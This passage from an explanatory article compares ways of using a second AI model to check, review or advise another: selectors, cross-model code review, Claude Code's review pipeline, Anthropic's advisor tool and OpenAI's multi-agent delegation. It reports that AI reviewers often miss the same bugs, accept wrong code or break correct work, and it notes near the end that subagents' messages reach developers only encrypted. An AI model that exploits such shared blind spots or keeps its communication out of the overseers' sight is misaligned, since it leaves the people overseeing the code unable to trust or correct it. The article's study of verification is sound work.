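A selector avoids anchoring because neither model reads the other's answer. Zhang and Shrestha built a selector for each pair of models from a small statistical classifier. The classifier uses features such as an answer's length and the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. The selector then returns the answer with the higher estimate.

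They measured the cost of a call as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens read and written. Costs and accuracies here are relative to calling the stronger model alone:

| Method | Cost | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews weaker | 2.8 times | −3.0 |
| Weaker model reviews stronger | 2.6 times | −1.6 |
| Selector | 1.9 times | +1.2 |

The selector was not clearly less accurate than review in any pair. It also used fewer tokens in every pair, because a reviewer has to read the whole draft and then writes nearly as much as it would have written alone. But written tokens usually cost more than read ones, and when the researchers counted each written token four times, the selector's cost advantage nearly disappeared.

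For many uses, a gain of 1.2 points still doesn't justify nearly doubling the cost, and on programming tasks the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The selector recovered only about 15% of the headroom, and it needs training questions with known answers. A simple rule that needs no such questions returned whichever answer its model had written with higher average probability. It scored 3.7 points lower than the stronger model alone. A commercial judging model that read both answers added 4.1 points for a small fee.

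*When Agents Disagree* (2026) compared a judge that picked the best of several answers with a model that merged them into one. The judge did better by nearly four standard deviations, but the comparison covered only a single round of merging.

Models that discuss their answers can sometimes reach a right answer that neither wrote at first, which a selector can never do. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) tested this on turning written descriptions of business problems into mathematical optimisation models. Two teams of agents debated their solutions and reached the right answer in 8 of the 34 cases where both had started wrong. In the 30 cases where only one team had started right, debate ended on the right answer 26 times, while two selectors picked it 23 and 16 times. The counts are small, but selection is evidently not the best use of a second model on every task.

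### Claude and Codex on programming problems

The largest model in the 96-direction study had 72 billion parameters, and none was a frontier system. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, and both models used a high reasoning setting. The 116 tasks were medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest questions. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then returned a final program without being able to run any code.

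| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

The results fit the earlier pattern, and no reviewed condition beat Claude working alone. Claude's review added 18.1 points to GPT-5.5's score, but the pair passed two fewer tasks than Claude alone, at almost twice the cost. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke four times as many as it fixed. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with a faulty rewrite.

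Each order differs clearly from its own writer's baseline, but the difference between the two orders is not statistically significant. The two models also differ so much in solo accuracy that the experiment can't separate reviewing skill from general ability.

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, which is harder to explain as capability transfer because no stronger model was involved. Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 had checked less than Claude on its first attempt, which took 39 seconds on average, compared with 86 for Claude. A second pass would then do work that Claude had already done. If so, any competent second review would have produced part of the 18.1-point gain from Claude's review. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with reasoning, since one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program.

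Among closed models of similar ability, the result depends heavily on which one reviews. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, analysed reviews of answers to multiple-choice questions on which models often disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly alone. Both also reviewed drafts by Claude Haiku 5.5, which had 786 correct. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 correct ones to wrong, leaving 762 correct, fewer than either model got alone. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and changed 66 to wrong, leaving 813 correct.

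One reviewer answered ten more questions correctly than the stronger model did alone. As with the close pairs among the open models, the difference came mostly from how many right answers the reviewer changed to wrong ones, which could not be predicted from its solo score. With drafts from the weaker GPT-5.4-nano, the best reviewer reached only 78.0%, while discarding the drafts and using another model's independent answers gave 80.3%.

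### When the base model has the last word

Many systems send criticism back to the base model and let it decide what to change. This removes the risk that a reviewer will rewrite good work, but the base model may ignore correct criticism.

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such designs on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in every role. The first is a pipeline in which one model call plans, another solves, and a third acts as critic, approving the solution or sending it back with objections. The second is a discussion in which three calls work on one shared answer and submit it only when all three approve. Both designs could try again after a grader rejected a submission.

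The pipeline's critic was more reliable, with 86.1% of its warnings pointing to a real error, compared with 64.4% in the discussion. But useful criticism changed the next answer in only 33.6% of cases in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. It led to a correct repair in 5.1% of cases in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion. The discussion solved 89.2% of the problems and the pipeline solved 85.2%.

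Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered the share of useful criticism that changed the answer to 17.5%, since the solver could acknowledge an objection and leave the answer alone. Placing the criticism directly in the solver's working context gave a final score of 86.3%, slightly better than the original pipeline, even though only 22.7% of useful criticism changed the answer. How often criticism changes the answer therefore can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. The two main designs also differ in who sees the current answer and who must approve it, and a rule that makes everyone work on the same draft will itself produce more changes to the answer.

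Ignoring criticism helps when the criticism is wrong. When the critic objected to a correct answer, the pipeline kept that answer 92% of the time and the discussion kept it 71% of the time. Making criticism harder to ignore also makes false alarms more damaging.

Every role used the same weights, so these gains can't come from a stronger model, but they did take much more computation. A single model that could retry after a rejection solved 78.8% of the problems with about 48,000 tokens per problem, while the pipeline used 400,000 and the discussion 616,000.

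### Longer reasoning, tests and cheap first drafts

Extended reasoning might let a reviewer check a draft without being led by it. Zhang and Shrestha turned it on for Qwen3-8B in two mathematics setups, using 500 questions. When Qwen3-8B reviewed drafts from Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93% of the correct answers that only it had found, up from 77% without extended reasoning. Only three of the 18 it lost were replaced by Llama's answer, so anchoring on this much weaker model had almost disappeared. The final score was still 2.8 points below that of Qwen3-8B alone.

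Even with extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B continued to follow the larger Qwen3-32B, whose drafts came from runs without extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B alone was right on 482 of the 500 questions, while the larger model's drafts were right on at most 436. Yet Qwen3-8B lost 21 of the 64 right answers that only it had found, switching to the larger model's answer in 14 of those cases. When both models used extended reasoning, they scored 96–98% alone, which left too little room to measure what review adds.

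Real code reviewers can also run tests, which Xiang and colleagues did not allow. So far, tests that a model writes for itself have helped less than one might expect. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished code. Each judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and on average the models were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one by the same agent, but a model's own tests passed the correct version and failed the wrong one in only 4–19% of pairs. An agent had already submitted each wrong version as finished, so the wrong code contained mistakes that at least one model had missed.

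More effort helps a reviewing model somewhat. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes to the Django web framework and let them write and run tests. Raising the effort setting from low to high cut the share of wrong changes that Opus accepted from 67% to 45%, the lowest share for any model at any setting. These figures may overstate the models' errors, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not have required what the failing test checked.

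Decisive tests make a much larger difference. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the results of the official tests. Five became better at both catching defects and accepting correct work, and two classified all 122 held-out cases correctly. Larger models were not consistently better. In deployment, nobody has those official tests. A model that reviews the online shop's date function can run it on 03/04/2026, but the output helps only if the model knows whether the supplier meant 3 April or 4 March.

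These three studies test verifiers, because the models were asked to judge answers rather than rewrite them. The studies still matter for review, since a model has to tell wrong code from right to know when to rewrite it.

Another objection is that Zhang and Shrestha define transfer by outcome. If a reviewer finds and corrects a real error in the draft, the correction still counts as transfer whenever the reviewer would have solved the problem alone. Their figures therefore can't measure how much checking reviewers do. This hardly matters to an operator deciding whether to pay for two calls, since the stronger model would have given the right answer anyway.

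The operator may, however, want the weaker model to go first because it is cheaper. On short tasks, reviewing every draft removes that saving. In the programming experiment, a GPT-5.5 draft cost $0.190 and Claude's review added $0.253, while Claude needed only $0.226 to solve the problem from scratch. The pair would have been cheaper than Claude alone only if Claude had reviewed fewer than about one draft in seven. If each draft had cost $0.02, Claude could have reviewed about 80% of them. The operator then needs a way to choose which drafts to review, and every wrong draft accepted without review counts as a false acceptance.

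The calculation may differ for long tasks, where reading a finished change can cost far less than making it again. GitHub's coding agent has a feature called Rubber Duck, in which a model from another developer criticises the agent's plans and code at a few points during the work. On a benchmark of large programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as the critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub's announcement gives neither the cost of the combination nor GPT-5.4's own score on those tasks. If GPT-5.4 alone would have done as well as the pair, the improvement could come from its own ability rather than from verification.

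## What makes a second opinion independent

A second model that is no better than the first can still help if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Two checkers are independent when their errors coincide no more often than they would by chance. How different the checkers look doesn't show whether they are independent. A model from another company may overlook the same bug as the first model, while a second run of the first model may catch it.

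Suppose each of two checkers misses an error with probability m. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability m². If their misses have correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, both miss it with probability

m² + r·m(1 − m).

This follows from the definition of r, which is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds m², divided by the largest possible excess, m − m². With m = 0.2, one checker alone misses 20% of errors, while two checkers both miss 4% if r = 0 and 13.6% if r = 0.6. The second checker therefore catches 80% of the errors the first misses when r = 0, but only 32% when r = 0.6.

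Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help. A correlation of 0.6 between checkers' misses could arise if all of them miss the same 13% or so of errors and each overlooks any other error 8% of the time, at random. Each checker alone then misses about 20% of errors, two together miss 13.6%, and five still miss 13.0%. If their misses were unrelated, five checkers with the same individual miss rate would together miss 0.03%.

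A better second checker also reduces joint misses, even if the correlation stays the same. If the second checker misses 10% of errors instead of 20%, and r is still 0.6, 9.2% of errors get past both checkers. So an experiment that counts only the errors two reviewers find between them can't show whether the second one was more independent or just better.

### Context, time, role and model

Song lists four ways to separate a reviewer from the model that wrote the work. The reviewer can work in a fresh context. It can review only once, with no memory of earlier rounds. It can have a role that isn't subordinate to the writer's, which gives it less reason to defer. Or it can be a different model, usually from another developer. Any of these might make the reviewer and writer less likely to make the same errors, but none guarantees it.

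The first three have done little so far. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same material both in the session that produced it and in fresh sessions, then compared pairs of reviews by measuring their overlap, which is the share of all errors found by the pair that both reviews found. The overlap averaged 59.9% between a review in the original session and a fresh one, and 52.2% between two fresh reviews, so a fresh context didn't visibly change which errors Claude noticed. In Song's earlier work, a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more real errors. Song also ran a small pilot with separate worker, verifier and director roles, but the later stages could read the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

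Changing the model made more difference. Fresh Claude reviews overlapped 46.1% with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 36.5% with reviews by Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this drop may come from differences in ability, because overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors.

### What a second model found among 150 errors

These comparisons come from the experiment with 150 planted errors, five in each of 30 pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the material. Song compared ten review conditions, with 90 sessions each. Four conditions used Claude as the reviewer. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model reviewing both with and without the original request.

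The main comparison gave the reviewers only the finished work:

| Reviews | Planted errors found | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 | 37.3% |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42.7% |
| Two by Claude | 64 | 42.7% |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 | 56.7% |

One Claude review found 56 errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85. Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. The counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their misses, and with no correlation the two would have found about 96 errors together.

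The experiment can't distinguish the effect of using a different model from that of using a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and one review from each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Separating the two effects would require several models to write material and each to review its own work and the others'.

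The records also have problems, most of which Song reports after an audit. Song excluded one run of 30 self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so they may not have been the model's own output. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which a call to another company's model had failed. These had originally been counted as reviews that found nothing. The remaining Claude records have no raw output to check them against. The program that matched findings to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

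The main comparison used the best of Claude's three fresh runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. But mixed pairs found more errors than pairs of Claude reviews whichever runs were used. Pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7% of the errors, and mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7%.

The case for using a second model looks weaker on code than on documentation. On code, fresh Claude reviews had an F1 score of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. F1 penalises false alarms as well as missed errors. On documentation, every condition with another company's model scored higher than every condition with Claude. Song did not test whether these differences exceed chance.

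Different models also make their own mistakes. About 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most often, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool in Claude's text as nonexistent.

### Different companies, similar errors

Models from different companies might make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers to each question would have produced 33%. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

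Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when they came from different developers. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An operator who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the new models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

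Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer would then be marked as making the same mistake. The 60% also measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not a value of r, which describes how often they are wrong together.

Forecasting research gives a direct estimate of correlation, though it measures the size and direction of errors rather than misses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two code reviewers each missed 20% of errors and their misses correlated at 0.77, both would miss 16.3% of errors. Song's counts, at about 0.3, suggest that misses in code review may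 be less correlated than errors in forecasting, where a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors can also make a judge favour related models. Kim and colleagues graded each model's answers against another model's answers, as happens when a developer has a language model grade others without access to the correct answers. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it gave the same wrong answer itself. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

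Researchers had previously found that models prefer text they wrote themselves, but the bias in this test can occur without that preference. Hiding the author's name or telling the judge to be impartial would not remove it. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure each judge's error rate on each model before relying on the judge's scores.

### Claude reviewing Claude

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a large practical test of review by the same model, since Claude writes about 90% of the product's own code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe the path of a typical change:

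1. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and checks the code's style. A second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. The author, a person or a Claude session, opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Standard automated checks must pass before the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
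4. A separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.
6. The automated checks run again on the latest version of the shared code. Anthropic's staff then use the change before a gradual release, and engineers can quickly switch it off or undo it.

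The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It watches for any rise in incidents or in changes that engineers have to undo. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers undid fell by more than 40%.

These figures show that the process coped with the volume, but not which layer was responsible. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. Engineers can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting the change, and bugs that nobody notices don't lead to reverts.

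Anthropic announced the bug-hunting layer as a product in March, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, in the company's internal results, the share of changes that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Independence matters for the bugs that all the agents missed, and neither figure counts those.

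Voters only decide which bug reports to keep, so they can't recover a bug that nobody reported. If the agents that look for bugs all have the same blind spot, they will miss the same bugs. The voters may also unanimously reject a correct report if they share a mistaken belief about the code.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, makes a similar objection: every AI reviewer in Anthropic's description is Claude, so its votes are not independent. Osmani had made much the same point in the June essay, four months before co-writing the account of Anthropic's process: "Four copies of one model is a single reviewer with a larger invoice." Song's results suggest that this goes slightly too far, since the second Claude review did find eight more errors.

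More review also has drawbacks that have little to do with independence. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer focused mostly on existing code. Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change.

### Another run or another company's model

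The argument for staying with one model is strongest for slips, such as a forgotten case, that another run would probably not repeat. In Song's experiment, two fresh Claude reviews shared only about half of their findings, so a second run could add something. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on producing structured files, a separate grader raised success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Those tests support separating the checking from the work, but Osmani reports no comparison between a grader from the same model family and one from another.

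A different model can also be a worse reviewer. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the original request, scored 4.6 F1 points lower than Claude did in a fresh session. In the programming experiment with Claude and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it fixed.

Unlike slips, some mistakes recur in every run, and more runs of the same model will not catch them. In paddo's benchmark, which replays real changes to a large codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users at four different effort settings, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. These are selected examples, and they concern writing code rather than reviewing it. Changing the model does not always help either, since none of the models passed on another change.

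Logs from paddo's own projects give a rough idea of what a model from a second company adds after Claude has reviewed a change. In 51 of these second reviews over five weeks, Grok, Gemini or GPT models in Codex found at least one serious bug 29 times. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files. About a quarter of the findings were wrong, and Claude discarded those after checking them against the code.

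The 29 serious finds are less impressive than they look. They came from only about ten changes, and 12 came from a single large one. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, and some of the bugs entered the code after its review. Most importantly, paddo didn't run a second Claude review on the same changes, so nobody knows how many of the bugs it would have found. Song's experiment includes that comparison, but it used planted errors and older models.

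Osmani's June essay cites another engineer's test as evidence that reviewers should differ. Four commercial review tools examined 146 real changes and flagged 617 places in the code. Of those places, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. But the test covered what the tools reported, not the bugs they missed, and four tools that raised random false alarms would also rarely agree.

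Tests can supply evidence that doesn't depend on another model's judgment. Osmani's November article recommends property tests, in which a programmer states a rule that should always hold and a program generates thousands of inputs that might break it. For the online shop, the rule could be that writing a date in a supplier's format and reading it back returns the same date. A program that tried 3 April with the British supplier's format would soon expose the bug, whichever model wrote the function. But the rule can still inherit a blind spot from the agent that writes it. If that agent assumes that every supplier puts the day first, thousands of inputs will seem to confirm the assumption, but none will be an American date.

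Review by the model that wrote the code is already common. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about agents reviewing their own code. The figure doesn't show whether the agents review in a fresh context.

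For most respondents to the same survey, AI review supplements human review, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. A human reviewer may miss different problems than a model does, but only if they read the code thoroughly, and 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

To find out which kind of second review is worth paying for, an operator can collect bugs that the first reviewer missed, give the code changes that contained them to another run of the same model and to a different model, and count the bugs each one catches. Anthropic already turns past incidents into tests for its reviewer, and it adopts a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score improves. Few organisations keep the records needed for this comparison. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said theirs track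 the defects that reach production.

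## Advice and delegation during a task

When a reviewer finds a bad plan in finished work, much of that work has to be redone. The online shop's lone agent went wrong before it wrote any code, because it never checked where else the date function was used. A second model that joins at that point can stop the mistake before it affects the code and tests. It can also take over part of the work, such as searching for every place that uses the function, so the first model reads a short report instead of hundreds of files.

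Advice and delegation both use extra tokens, and a single agent often does better with extra tokens too. A fair test therefore compares the pair or team with a single agent that has the same token budget. Few published results include that comparison.

### How a call to the advisor works

Anthropic's advisor tool lets a working model get advice during a task from a second model, which must be at least as capable as the first. The working model makes an empty call, and the server sends its transcript to the advisor. The working model chooses when to ask but can't phrase a question, because nothing it puts in the call reaches the advisor. According to Anthropic, the transcript includes the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and whatever the working model has written so far in its current turn. The working model pauses while the advisor writes, then continues with the advice in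 its context. If the call fails, it continues without advice.

The empty call is useful when a model has misunderstood its task. Such a model would probably ask the wrong question, but an advisor with the whole transcript can notice the misunderstanding. However, reading the transcript is expensive. *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, reading a 100,000-token transcript would cost an advisor $1, and writing a typical reply would cost about 8 cents. Developers can have Anthropic's server store the transcript between calls at a discount, which pays off from about the third call. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, each call reads the whole transcript afresh.

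Reviewers sometimes follow a wrong draft, and base models sometimes ignore correct criticism. Anthropic's suggested instructions for coding are meant to prevent both. They tell the working model to give the advice serious weight, but to depart from it if a recommended step fails or a file contradicts it. If the model's evidence points one way and the advice another, the model should call the advisor again and describe the conflict. The instructions also warn that when the model's own test passes, that is not evidence against the advice, since the test may not cover the problem the advisor raised.

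### What the advice adds

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 74.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Multilingual with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor, compared with 72.1% alone. The benchmark has 300 software problems in nine programming languages, so the gain is about eight problems, averaged over five trials. The cost per task fell by 11.9%. Advice can lower the total cost if a better plan saves the working model enough failed attempts.

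The two runs differed in more than the advisor, however. Sonnet could write reasoning text before acting in the run without the advisor, but the advised run turned that feature off and added Anthropic's suggested coding instructions. Some of the saving may therefore come from the missing reasoning text, and the advisor may have replaced part of Sonnet's own reasoning.

A cleaner comparison used BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Both runs had reasoning text turned off. The advised Haiku still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, which puts Sonnet at about 58%, but cost 85% less per task. Anthropic recommends that developers also test Opus alone, because without that score nobody can tell how much of Haiku's gain is capability transfer.

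Newer figures do include the stronger model alone. On SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score at 63% of the cost, as The Decoder reports from Anthropic's results. Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task. In a Chinese-language newsletter, circleghost, in *一個 Agent 不該做完所有事*, gives approximate values from Anthropic's chart:

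| Arrangement | Cost per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | $0.75 | 75.5% |
| Sonnet 5 advised by Fable 5 | $1.43 | 84% |
| Fable 5 alone | $2.24 | 91% |

The advisor nearly doubled Sonnet's cost, so the pair saves money only compared with Fable. Randomly assigning 46% of the tasks to Fable and the rest to Sonnet would have the same average cost without any advice, and would solve about 82.6% of the tasks (75.5 + 0.46 × 15.5). The advised pair's lead over random assignment is therefore between one and two points, which is small for values read off a chart.

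Another alternative is to run a single strong model at a low effort setting, which Martin (2026) recommends testing in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*. On the coding benchmark CursorBench 3.2, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, and would still have cost about 40% less at Fable 5's prices. On 50 very hard programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 11.5% at its lowest effort setting, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at its highest, for $19.00. A cheap model with an advisor should therefore be compared with the strong model at several effort settings, not only the most expensive one.

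### When to ask

For coding tasks, Anthropic recommends that the working model call the advisor after reading a few files but before writing anything. On difficult tasks, it recommends another call once there are test results for the advisor to read.

Some models need prompting to ask for advice. When Anthropic reminded Haiku 4.5 of the advisor before its second turn, Haiku's pass rate rose by about 7 points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet models and slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus models.

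Reminders can also come too early. Haiku called the advisor immediately in nearly all reminded runs, and Sonnet did so in 74% of them. Anthropic found that a reminder at turn 2 was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points on tasks where the model would normally first call the advisor at turn 7 or later. At turn 2 the advisor has little to read beyond the request, and the early call can replace a better-informed one later. The early reminder did no harm on a browsing task where the model already consulted the advisor in 86% of runs.

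The best rule for consulting the advisor also depends on the kind of work. Telling Haiku to consult the advisor before its first change to any file raised its pass rate on a coding benchmark by about 7.5 points, but a close variant of that instruction lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a set of 1,266 browsing questions.

Advice at the start may matter less than these recommendations imply. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, from a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, describes an experiment in which Martin had Fable 5 advise Sonnet 5 on a long optimisation task. The pair made about 90% of the improvement that Fable made alone, at 34% of the token cost. But the options Fable ranked highest at the start tended to work least well. The benefit came from later checkpoints, when Fable redirected Sonnet away from the small gains it tended to keep pursuing. This is one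 engineer's experiment on one task, but it suggests that an advisor is more useful once there is evidence to interpret.

The benefit shrinks as the working model approaches the advisor's ability, according to Anthropic's documentation. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the working model's plan is wrong with probability q. The advice repairs a wrong plan with probability r and spoils a right one with probability h. If a task succeeds exactly when its plan is right, the advice changes the success rate by

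qr − (1 − q)h.

With r = 0.5 and h = 0.05, a model whose plans are wrong 30% of the time gains 11.5 points. A model whose plans are wrong 10% of the time gains half a point, and one whose plans are wrong 5% of the time loses about two points. In practice, r would probably also be lower for a strong model, because the advisor would be more likely to make the same mistakes that the model still makes.

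### A small model that advises a large one

A much weaker model can usefully advise a stronger one if it knows something the stronger one doesn't. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open-weight models to advise commercial models whose weights they couldn't change. For each training task, the advisor wrote several pieces of advice, the commercial model attempted the task with each one, and a program or another model scored the results. Training then made the advisor more likely to write the kind of advice that had led to high scores. The researchers trained each advisor with a cheap commercial model, then paired it with an expensive one.

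In some of the tests, a 7-billion-parameter advisor had to learn preferences that users never stated. One user, Matei, wanted ten-word reviews. The advisor recommended 500 to 600 words before training and eight to ten after. GPT-5 earned 85–100% of the possible reward on these tasks with trained advisors, compared with 40–60% with the best fixed prompts found by other methods. GPT-5 had no other way to learn what Matei wanted, so the gain came from new information, not from better reasoning.

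An advisor can also supply specialised knowledge. On tax calculations, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 cases. GPT-5.2 first attempted the calculation, then read the advice and revised its answer. A second attempt might have helped by itself, so the test also included an untrained advisor. With GPT-4.1 mini as the working model, accuracy was 64.8% alone and 76.8% with a trained advisor, but fell to 52.0% with an untrained one, which shows that poor advice can be worse than none. The trained and untrained versions made the same number of calls, so extra calls can't explain the difference between them.

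In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, the advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8, because GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge in the advice. The scores measure similarity to a reference translation, and a human expert got 51.6. In the tax results, the stronger model gained more, with GPT-5.2 improving by 18.4 points and GPT-4.1 mini by 12. The benefit seems to depend more on what the model lacks than on its general ability. GPT-4o mini made no significant gain on MATH-500, where the advisor had nothing useful to learn.

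Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the large model decide when to ask for advice, as Anthropic's tool does, but frontier models rarely asked. For software tasks, the researchers instead provided advice every five steps. An untrained advisor shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's work from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of issues solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought the share back to 61.2% and kept most of the reduction in steps, at 14.4. The same advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3 without affecting how many issues it solved.

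When developers can change the working model's weights, training it directly works better than training an advisor for it. On the Kalamang task, direct training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while a trained advisor raised it to 39.0.

### Separate contexts for separate work

An advised model still does the whole task in one context. Every file it opens and every search result it gets stays there, leaving less room for what it needs next. Delegation moves some of this material into a separate context.

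OpenAI offers delegation in a feature named Multi-agent, available in beta with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. A developer turns it on in a request, and the model that handles the request becomes the root agent. The root agent can create subagents, which can create their own. Each has its own task and its own context, and the root agent combines their results into the final answer. OpenAI's server gives the agents six actions:

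| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and gives it a task |
| `send_message` | Leaves a message for an agent without starting a new turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes it |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for news from other agents |
| `interrupt_agent` | Stops an agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Lists the agents, what each is doing and its latest task |

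By default, three subagents can be active at a time, with no fixed limit on how many the root agent creates in total. They all use the same model and the same tools as the root agent. Any gain must therefore come from extra work, parallel work or separate contexts, since no stronger model takes part. (The agents' messages to one another reach the developer only in encrypted form.)

The root agent also determines how much of its own history to pass to a subagent. The full history includes the reasons for the task, but it crowds the subagent's context from the start. With a two-line brief, the context stays focused on the task, but the subagent lacks any information the brief leaves out.

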